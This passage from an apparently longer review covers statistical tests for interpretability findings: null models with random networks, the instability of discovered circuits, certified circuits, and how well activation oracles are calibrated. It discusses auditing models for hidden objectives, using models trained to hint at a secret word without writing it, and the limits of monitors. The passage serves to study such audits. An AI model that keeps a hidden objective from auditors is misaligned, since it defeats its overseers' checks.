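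Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They gave it random weights instead of trained ones, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe of this untrained network also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Méloux and colleagues list similar findings by other researchers for heat maps, circuits and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

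### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a researcher tests 600 features of a network for a link with sentiment, and none of them has one. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 600 × 0.05 = 30 features will pass anyway. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, but it also discards many weak but real effects. A more lenient method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. At a rate of 5%, a researcher who reports 40 features should expect about two to be false.

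Shuffling the labels is another way to correct for searching through many features, because each shuffle repeats the same search. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured how much each feature's average activation differed between two groups of inputs, and the largest difference was 31.55. It then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55.

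Corrections like these would not fully solve the problem with BERT. The salmon's brain had no connection with the photographs, so its significant voxels were pure noise. But an untrained network's activations do depend on the words it receives. Even with random weights, "wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues call the correlations in their random BERT spurious, but some of them are probably real. If so, ten times as many reviews would make them more significant, and they would pass the Bonferroni threshold too, but they still would not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

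### Null models

To guard against that mistake, Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. They score every result with the same statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The trained network passes at the 0.05 level only if at most four of the 100 match it.

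In a trained BERT given 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The result was much clearer in a test for spatial information in Pythia-160m, another small language model, where the final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations.

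If a probe fails the test, its accuracy is poor evidence that training created the representation, but the layer may still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues note that much of the information about parts of speech is already available in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it.

The choice of null model determines which mistakes a test can catch. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, and compares each one with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A concept that passes is more prominent in the network being studied than in most networks that learned something else. Shuffling is too easy a test here because shuffled values are jagged, whereas these networks compute smooth functions of space and time, so every smooth concept passed by more than five standard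 deviations.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies whether models' explanations of themselves are accurate, uses two null models to rule out different errors. Each is a direction in activation space, and the test is whether pushing the network's activations along it changes the result. The first direction is fitted to shuffled labels, which shows whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The second is drawn at random with the same statistical spread as real activations, which shows whether almost any typical direction would produce it.

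Comparing a probe with one trained on a random network matters less when nobody claims that training created the representation. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot only wants a monitor that flags dangerous advice. A probe that works equally well on an untrained network is still a working detector. But it probably responds to the wording of the conversation rather than anything the model has learned about danger, so it could miss dangerous advice in unusual wording.

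### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues call passing a test against random networks "a very low bar". They trace most failures of interpretability methods to non-identifiability, but distinguish it from three other problems.

Estimation error arises because the data are a finite sample, so larger samples reduce it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives the example of circuits that change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

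Misspecification means the researcher's set of candidate explanations does not contain a good one. Suppose a network represents a property with two units, and the property is present when exactly one of them is active. A linear probe, which draws a single straight boundary, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, however much data it has. A researcher might conclude that the network does not represent the property when the probe was too limited to find it.

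Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit equally well and more data of the same kind would not separate them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's output without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates.

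They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data could not have resolved the ambiguity. Nobody can run such an exhaustive check on a large language model, so the extent of the ambiguity there is unknown.

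The fourth problem is a mismatch between what researchers estimate and what they claim. They may claim that a model uses a property when a probe has shown only a correlation. They can also measure precisely how much the output changes when they switch off one component, but this does not show that the behaviour is located there, because other components may do the same job.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that this mismatch is common in mechanistic interpretability. They examined ten papers for the assumptions that would justify a causal claim. None had a section on these assumptions, and eight relied wholly or partly on a measure of fit instead. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately and had one person classify them, so the result does not show how common the practice is. They also report no such section in a larger group of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the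 people who classified those papers worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to reveal one.

Their remedy comes from econometrics, where researchers normally state such assumptions. A paper would say whether its claim is causal and which assumptions the claim needs. It would then test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

### A formal definition of the task

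Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices. The first is a probability distribution μ over causal queries, the questions about the network that an explanation should answer. An example is how the output would change if someone fixed the value of one unit. The second choice is a set E of admissible explanations, and the third is a measure D of the discrepancy between an explanation's answer and the network's. The expected error of an explanation e is then:

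L(e) = the average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the member of E with the smallest L(e). The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves this minimum, ignoring differences that the researcher declared irrelevant in advance. The table applies the definition to the medical chatbot.

| | Probe for truthfulness | Circuit for questions about drugs |
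|---|---|---|
| Queries (μ) | Given the activations for a statement, how likely is the statement to be true? | What does the chatbot output when certain components are switched off? |
| Admissible explanations (E) | Linear classifiers on one layer's activations | Subsets of the network's components and connections |
| Discrepancy (D) | Classification error | Distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full network's |

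The four failures correspond to parts of this definition. Estimation error arises because researchers can try only some of the queries, on some of the inputs. Misspecification means that even the best member of E has a large error, and non-identifiability means that several members tie for the smallest error. A mismatch is a claim about queries that μ leaves out. For example, the probe in the table involves only observation, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the chatbot uses what the probe detects.

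More varied queries distinguish between more explanations but require more experiments. A larger set E makes a close fit easier to find but also makes ties more likely. People can keep track of only a handful of interacting parts, so an accurate explanation with hundreds of components may not help anyone understand the network.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

One of two reasons explanations can tie is underspecification, which means there is too little evidence to tell rival explanations apart. Suppose every test question that names the patient's two drugs also mentions the sister who takes them. The chatbot may be responding to the drug names or to the sister, and both explanations fit. A question that names the drugs without mentioning the sister would help show which is right. Restricting the set of explanations, for instance to simpler probes, can also help.

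When a behaviour is overdetermined, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce it. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a small system. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. A circuit can include both units, only A, only B, or neither, and any unit left out is set to 0.

The table gives the expected error of each circuit when X is 1 half the time. In the middle column, the researcher only observes the output. In the right-hand column, half the queries are observations, and the rest are divided equally among setting A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1.

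| Circuit | Error, observation only | Error, with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.125 |
| B only | 0 | 0.125 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Three circuits fit the observations equally well. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie, because A and B are interchangeable and any choice between them would be arbitrary. The tie can be broken by intervening on the system. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A.

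The network has both pathways, so choosing one would be a mistake. The researcher needs interventions that reveal every pathway, or a coarser description that merges them. If neither is available, the researcher should report that either pathway would suffice. This matters for safety because a developer who finds and disables one pathway behind dangerous advice may leave another intact. McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect" in 2023, in which disabling components that had seemed important failed to change a model's behaviour. In the small example the researcher knows where to intervene, but in a large network the redundant pathways may vary with context, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

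Méloux and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods as one way to express this ambiguity. If the researcher starts by giving each of the four circuits a probability of 1/4, one observation with X = 1 eliminates the empty circuit and raises each of the others to 1/3. A million more observations would change nothing, but the two interventions above would then leave only the circuit with both units. This uncertainty fits awkwardly into the usual division between aleatoric and epistemic because it comes from ignorance, yet more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

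### Objections and replies

Méloux and colleagues reject the idea, which they associate with mechanistic interpretability, that a network has one true explanation. They think the right description depends on its purpose, but that the best explanation is a matter of fact once someone has chosen the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of discrepancy.

A stricter pragmatist could drop the uniqueness requirement altogether. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers accepting any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or helps people to control it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lends this position some support by pointing to the field's fast-growing number of success stories. But explanations that agree on every tested case can disagree on new ones, and a safety verdict has to cover new cases.

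Philosophers of science also point out that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions, but this does not remove the conflict in the XOR experiment, where the researchers kept both the question and the type of explanation fixed. A better reply is that circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this across different inputs for the same task. The paper's own circuits, however, were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to check in each case whether two circuits are rival explanations.

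Researchers dispute some of the evidence for false explanations. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that replacing part of a network's activations can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the output changes as expected, but only because the replacement activated a different pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The definition could then rule out explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept.

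Another dispute concerns sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that these can find apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but partly due to the automatic system used to interpret the features. If so, the test revealed a fault in the procedure as a whole but didn't show which part caused it.

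These objections weaken some of the examples and the demand for uniqueness, but they weaken the case for error estimates and null models much less. A pragmatist also needs those tools to know whether an explanation will keep working.

### Proposals from statisticians

Statisticians have begun to suggest their own tools. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews open problems in analyzing data with very many variables and includes a section on mechanistic interpretability. It compares the search for a circuit to a familiar statistical task, selecting a few relevant variables from an enormous number of candidates.

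Maleki and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, because researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete. Such a measure would be similar to R² in regression, which is 1 minus the ratio of unexplained to total variation. If the chatbot's score for the answer "yes" has a variance of 10 across a set of questions, and the circuit's predictions have a mean squared error of 2, the circuit explains 80% of the variation. But a high score would not make a circuit the only explanation. In the two-unit example, A and B each explain 100% of the variation in the output on their own.

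They also suggest adapting existing statistical methods to find circuits automatically. Sparse regression, for instance, penalises each additional component so that most drop out. When two components are near-duplicates, it tends to keep one almost arbitrarily, which would hide overdetermination. The group lasso, a variant that Maleki and colleagues mention for finding clusters of related neurons, keeps or drops whole groups. It could therefore select redundant components together if the researcher had put them in the same group.

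Finally, Maleki and colleagues call for multiple-testing methods in studies that screen thousands of neurons. They worry that many current findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgment, which makes it easy to select favourable cases. Multiple-testing methods would help, but the choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the significance threshold. Maleki and colleagues treat a probe's performance as evidence of whether the activations and the property are statistically independent. In an untrained BERT, the activations and the sentiment of a review are probably not independent, so a test of independence could produce a "dead salmon" even after proper correction for multiple comparisons.

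Combining multiple testing with random networks would avoid this, but it could take a lot of computation. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 600 tests would take 11,999 random networks. Adapting the method in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* to compare the highest score in the trained network with the highest score in each random one would take less computation. Nineteen random networks would then be enough for a test at the 0.05 level.

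## Experiments on how stable and well calibrated explanations are

If an explanation is a statistical estimate, researchers can measure its error by repeating the estimate under slightly different conditions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for circuits. They ran the usual discovery methods hundreds of times on three small language models and found that the circuits often changed a great deal.

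### How patching produces a circuit

A language model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". To find the parts of the model responsible, a researcher runs it on this sentence and on a corrupted version with other names. The researcher then reruns the original sentence, but makes one connection between components carry the value it had in the corrupted run. This is called patching, and the connection's score is the change it causes:

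score = output with the connection patched − output on the original sentence

The output here is a single number, such as how strongly the model favours "Anna" over "Tom". If patching lowers it from 3.0 to 2.2, the connection scores −0.8.

One sentence is weak evidence about the task in general, so researchers average each connection's score over a dataset of similar sentences. They then form the circuit with a selection rule that keeps the connections with the largest average effects, say the top 20, and removes any that lead nowhere.

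GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections. Scoring all of them exactly takes two runs per connection for each sentence, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 sentences. Most researchers therefore use a fast approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change in a connection's value by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in that value. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the original and corrupted inputs.

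Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks: the task with names, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the latter trained to follow instructions. To imitate collecting new data, the researchers used the bootstrap, drawing 100 datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeated examples, and ran the whole procedure on each.

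They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits of 20 connections share 14, each has six of its own, so the index is 14/26, or 0.54. For an index above 0.8, they would have to share at least 18. Differences in size also lower the index. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 has an index of only 0.10.

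### How much the circuits varied

Even the exact scores varied from sentence to sentence. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, so a connection could seem important in one sentence and irrelevant in another.

Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 sentences has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But when many connections have average scores close to the selection cutoff, slightly different data can still produce a very different circuit.

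The average overlap between bootstrapped circuits was 0.561 across all models and tasks. The table gives the overlap for each combination of model and task, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

| | Names | Verb agreement | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.08) | – |
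| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.21) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.21) |

The one perfect score is for a circuit with a single connection. The other seven combinations average 0.50. Several of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations. On the task with names, they disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of inputs, so their low overlap is weak evidence of how the model does the task. The later-year task is better evidence of instability, because those circuits matched the model on 79% of inputs but overlapped by only 0.42 and 0.33.

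Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.790 on average, and circuits from paraphrased prompts by 0.799. The paraphrase average excludes verb agreement because its prompts were too simple to reword. For the five combinations included in all three experiments, the average overlap was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts.

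That reading is doubtful, because new datasets should produce at least as much variation as resamples of an old one. Llama-3.2-1B's circuit error on the task with names also fell from 0.66 in the bootstrap experiment to 0.15 with new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than how they drew the sentences.

Changing the method had even larger effects. For the instruction-trained Llama, the researchers tried seven combinations of settings on each task and compared every circuit with the median one. The lowest overlap on the later-years task was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three. On the names task it was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six connections that shared one. Although the two later-years circuits had so little in common, each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs.

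The results were not random, however. When the researchers varied everything at once in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for later years, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and a handful each appeared in more than 80% of them.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap from at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the circuit with one connection meets this threshold. They point out that they studied small models, simple tasks with clear rules and a single family of discovery methods. Their measure also gives every connection equal weight, so it could miss a stable core of important connections among many unimportant ones that change between resamples.

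### Instability and non-identifiability

If several explanations fit equally well (non-identifiability), we would expect circuits to be unstable, but estimation error can also make them unstable. Suppose the 20th and 21st connections have true average scores of 0.50 and 0.49. Small samples will often rank them in the wrong order, though a large enough sample will get the order right.

Stability also does not prove that an explanation is unique. In the earlier example with two interchangeable units, a method that always broke ties in favour of unit A would return the same circuit every time and miss unit B.

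Some of the instability comes from the approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, noticed that EAP-IG gives each step between the two inputs equal weight, even if a connection's value barely changes during some steps and jumps during others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the value changed in that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the models about equally well.

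Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts and compared the circuits by sentence template. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. An average over both groups would describe a mixture that the model may never use on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

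They consider another kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit that works well on average can get terrible scores on particular prompts because the usual measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which inflates errors when the full model's effect is small. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit is off by 400%, although the absolute difference is only 0.04.

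### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that different circuits implement different mechanisms. They studied a task in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then sees its beginning again and must copy the word that came next. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They extracted three circuits for each group in each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

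Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but when the researchers tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, connections that seemed specific to one band helped with all of them. Comparing only the circuits' structure would have missed this and suggested that the models handle rare and common words differently. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands showed that the activations were also interchangeable.

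The tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked them on small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, switching off components had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

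This weakens the case for treating low overlap as a failed explanation. The discovery method may be another reason for the poor Llama results. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a slower method that removes connections one at a time. At the same circuit size, it recovered 79–99% of the accuracy of their larger models, while EAP-IG recovered only 2–15%. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured may therefore come from a method that finds bad circuits. Low overlap between bad circuits is not evidence that good ones would vary as much.

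A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They compared function on one copying task, with a smaller replication on verb agreement, and did not examine finer units such as features within a component.

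### Hypothesis tests for a single circuit

Resampling measures how much circuits vary, but a researcher may also want to test one published circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs. The test allows 40–60%.
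- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to run a known program, and both passed every test. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for predicting names and later years, two of the best-known results in the field, failed all three tests. About half the connections in the later-year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful to the model.

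Both circuits did much better in a more lenient test, reproducing the model significantly more faithfully than random circuits that kept 90% of its connections. They therefore contain real information about the model, even though they are neither complete nor minimal.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is good, and a small sample may be insufficient to reject it even when it is false. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect. For a safety claim, it would be better to assume that the circuit differs from the model until the data show otherwise.

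### Guarantees of stability

*Certified Circuits* offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a measured average. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs any discovery algorithm on what is left and repeats this 1,000 times. A connection enters the final circuit if the runs show, with high statistical confidence, that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold τ. The method rejects connections that are almost never selected and abstains on the rest. The decisions on accepted and rejected connections then stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where r is the following number rounded down:

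r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, this gives 9.96, so the guarantee covers nine changes.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for names and later years used 58% and 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were equally accurate. With 100 prompts per task, the guarantees covered nine changes for names and 50 for later years. The figure of 50 is less impressive than it looks because it required p = 0.99, so each run used only one prompt on average, and the circuit consists of connections that almost any sample that small would select. The certified circuit for names still has about 4,200 connections, too many for a person to follow.

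The guarantee covers changes to the data but not to the discovery algorithm or its settings. It also doesn't rule out a different circuit that works equally well. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the settings, counts how often each connection survives, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes and come from models with one to two billion parameters answering short factual prompts.

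Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful to the network across a continuous range of inputs or patched values. This is closer to what a safety case needs because it concerns the circuit's accuracy and not just its repeatability. *Certified Circuits* notes that the method relies on exact verification, which limits it to small models and datasets, such as images of handwritten digits.

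### Confidence in activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Researchers have proposed using oracles in audits, for instance to uncover a model's hidden objective. The oracle's answer is an explanation of the other model, so the oracle's confidence in that answer is separate from the other model's confidence in its own answers.

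Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether such confidence can be trusted. They used 20 copies of a target model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever writing it. They recorded each copy's activations as it processed prompts, such as a request for a hint, and gave them to an oracle, which had to name the word. They tested four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 6,000 samples each (20 copies, 100 prompts and three versions of the question put to the oracle). Without the activations, an oracle could be right only one time in 20.

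They compared five measures of confidence. The table gives the ranges of accuracy, expected calibration error and separation across the four oracles. Separation is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes, from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
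| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability among the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless as a guide to accuracy. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right 22% of the time. Its internal probabilities did contain some information about whether it was right. When the oracles had to choose among five confidence labels from "very low" to "very high", they favoured "very high" for nearly every answer, but they gave that label a higher probability when the answer was correct.

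When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement between repeated answers worked best overall as a measure of confidence. The researchers asked the same question 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. This share depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the temperature is too low, the oracle repeats the same answer whether or not it is right. For one oracle, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 cut the calibration error from 0.61 to 0.05. The best temperature differed between oracles, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it.

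Scoring only the 20 possible words gave the best separation and also raised accuracy. In nearly all the wrong free answers, the oracles had written none of these words, only a filler such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. Scoring the list found the right word in 32–48% of these cases, so the oracles had extracted more information than was in their answers. At least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were correct.

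An auditor searching for an unknown objective has no such list, and this method always picks something from the list, even when the correct answer isn't on it. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement at the default temperature of 1.0 when the auditor has neither a list nor labelled examples.

With labelled data, a statistical correction made almost every method well calibrated, but only when the correction and the test used the same secret words. When the researchers fitted the correction for one oracle on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the written number still had a calibration error of about 0.22, and the error for agreement rose from 0.06 to 0.09. A correction fitted on known secrets may therefore fail on the unknown ones that matter in an audit. All four oracles also came from the same training recipe.

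### What error estimates would change in a safety audit

An audit is of little use if another competent auditor would reach a different conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested whether this could happen under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. The study ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for a task with names, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved.

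Fewer than half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Early layers were identified as responsible in 47.9% of cases and late layers in 43.6%. Differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, explain part of the disagreement. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs led to different statements about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

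The study proposes that a provider file an explanation only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of the combinations, such as 80%. In this study, the share was 41.1%. Standardising the most influential setting, the measure used to evaluate circuits, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. These results cover one model and one task, and the rule can be unfair to a good method if the combinations include many bad ones. It would make sense to first exclude circuits that fail to reproduce the model. A statement that passes could still be false, because all the methods could share the same error.

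Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot finds a circuit of 20 connections behind its dangerous advice, disables it and cites this in the safety case. The auditor asks for 100 bootstrapped circuits and learns that 12 of the connections appear in almost all of them, while the other eight vary from circuit to circuit. This evidence supports the claim that those 12 contribute to the advice, but not that the developer has removed the whole mechanism. The auditor could ask the developer to use new wordings to look for dangerous advice again with the circuit disabled, and to run circuit discovery on whatever remains. If the developer claims only that the advice has stopped, those behavioural tests matter more than the circuit's stability.

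Calibrated confidence would also let the auditor decide which of an oracle's warnings to follow up. If missing a hidden objective would be 50 times as bad as running an investigation, the auditor should investigate whenever the probability of a hidden objective exceeds 1/50, or 2%. That requires good calibration at very low probabilities, and an average calibration error can easily hide poor calibration there. It also requires tests on models without secrets. Every target model in the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues had a secret, so their results don't measure how often an oracle would report a secret that does not exist.

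## Experiments that read a model's uncertainty from its internal states

Explanations of a model need error estimates, but interpretability can also help produce error estimates for the model's own answers. Several teams have tried to read from a language model's activations how likely an answer is to be correct. Their experiments provide strong evidence that the activations contain information about correctness, but no strong evidence that the model uses this information or that estimates based on it stay calibrated on new tasks.

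### Confidence from a model's outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. If the medical chatbot writes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers therefore tend to get lower probabilities, regardless of their quality.

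Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on factual questions with four options. After temperature scaling, the probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen letter had a calibration error of 0.046. It separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

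Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and records the probability the model assigns to the word "True". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was uninformative in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, although the entropy of the model's token probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

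The third approach measures how much sampled answers agree in meaning, for example with semantic entropy. If seven of ten replies call the painkiller safe and three call it unsafe, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. Related methods score the similarity of every pair of replies and estimate the number of distinct meanings from the resulting graph.

### The objection that agreement is only clustering

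Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that these methods cannot protect users from confident mistakes. Grouping replies by meaning can show that they agree, but they may all be wrong, just as a clustering algorithm can find tight groups in data that don't correspond to anything real.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True) because answers with high and low scores occupy different regions of the model's activation space. This extension is weak, since any score that depends on the activations would divide the space in some way. That includes the score of a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers, but they exempt such classifiers from their criticism, along with token probabilities and ensembles of separately trained models.

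Their own experiment found little agreement between the methods. They took the 10% of science questions that each method rated most uncertain for a model with 32 billion parameters. The sets for semantic entropy and P(True) had a Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, of 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of that size.

A defender could reply that uncertainty describes a model's beliefs, so a model with a firm false belief should get a low uncertainty score. Chen and colleagues answer that such a score is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already grade uncertainty methods by whether the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Defenders can also point out that agreement does well on standard tests, but Chen and colleagues think these averages hide the stable errors, which matter most.

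Tan, Sun and colleagues had already tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error stable if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's default answer, and compared stable with unstable errors in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of separation across the four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

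| Method | Stable errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy does badly on stable errors almost by definition, since an error counts as stable only if the samples agree. This definition does not explain the results for the other methods. Token probability, which involves no clustering, also did badly, and P(True) beat it on stable errors in six of the eight comparisons. Stable errors are therefore hard for every method to detect, and clustering is only part of the reason.

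Tan and colleagues found that unstable errors became much rarer as models grew, while stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking for agreement should therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' mistakes.

The last row of the table suggests a partial remedy. Tan and colleagues fed the answer to a second language model, trained another probe on that model's activations and combined the two scores. This helps because different models tend to make different stable errors. A larger model from another company made only 9.6% of the stable errors that one 14-billion-parameter model made.

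### Probes for correctness and steering of stated confidence

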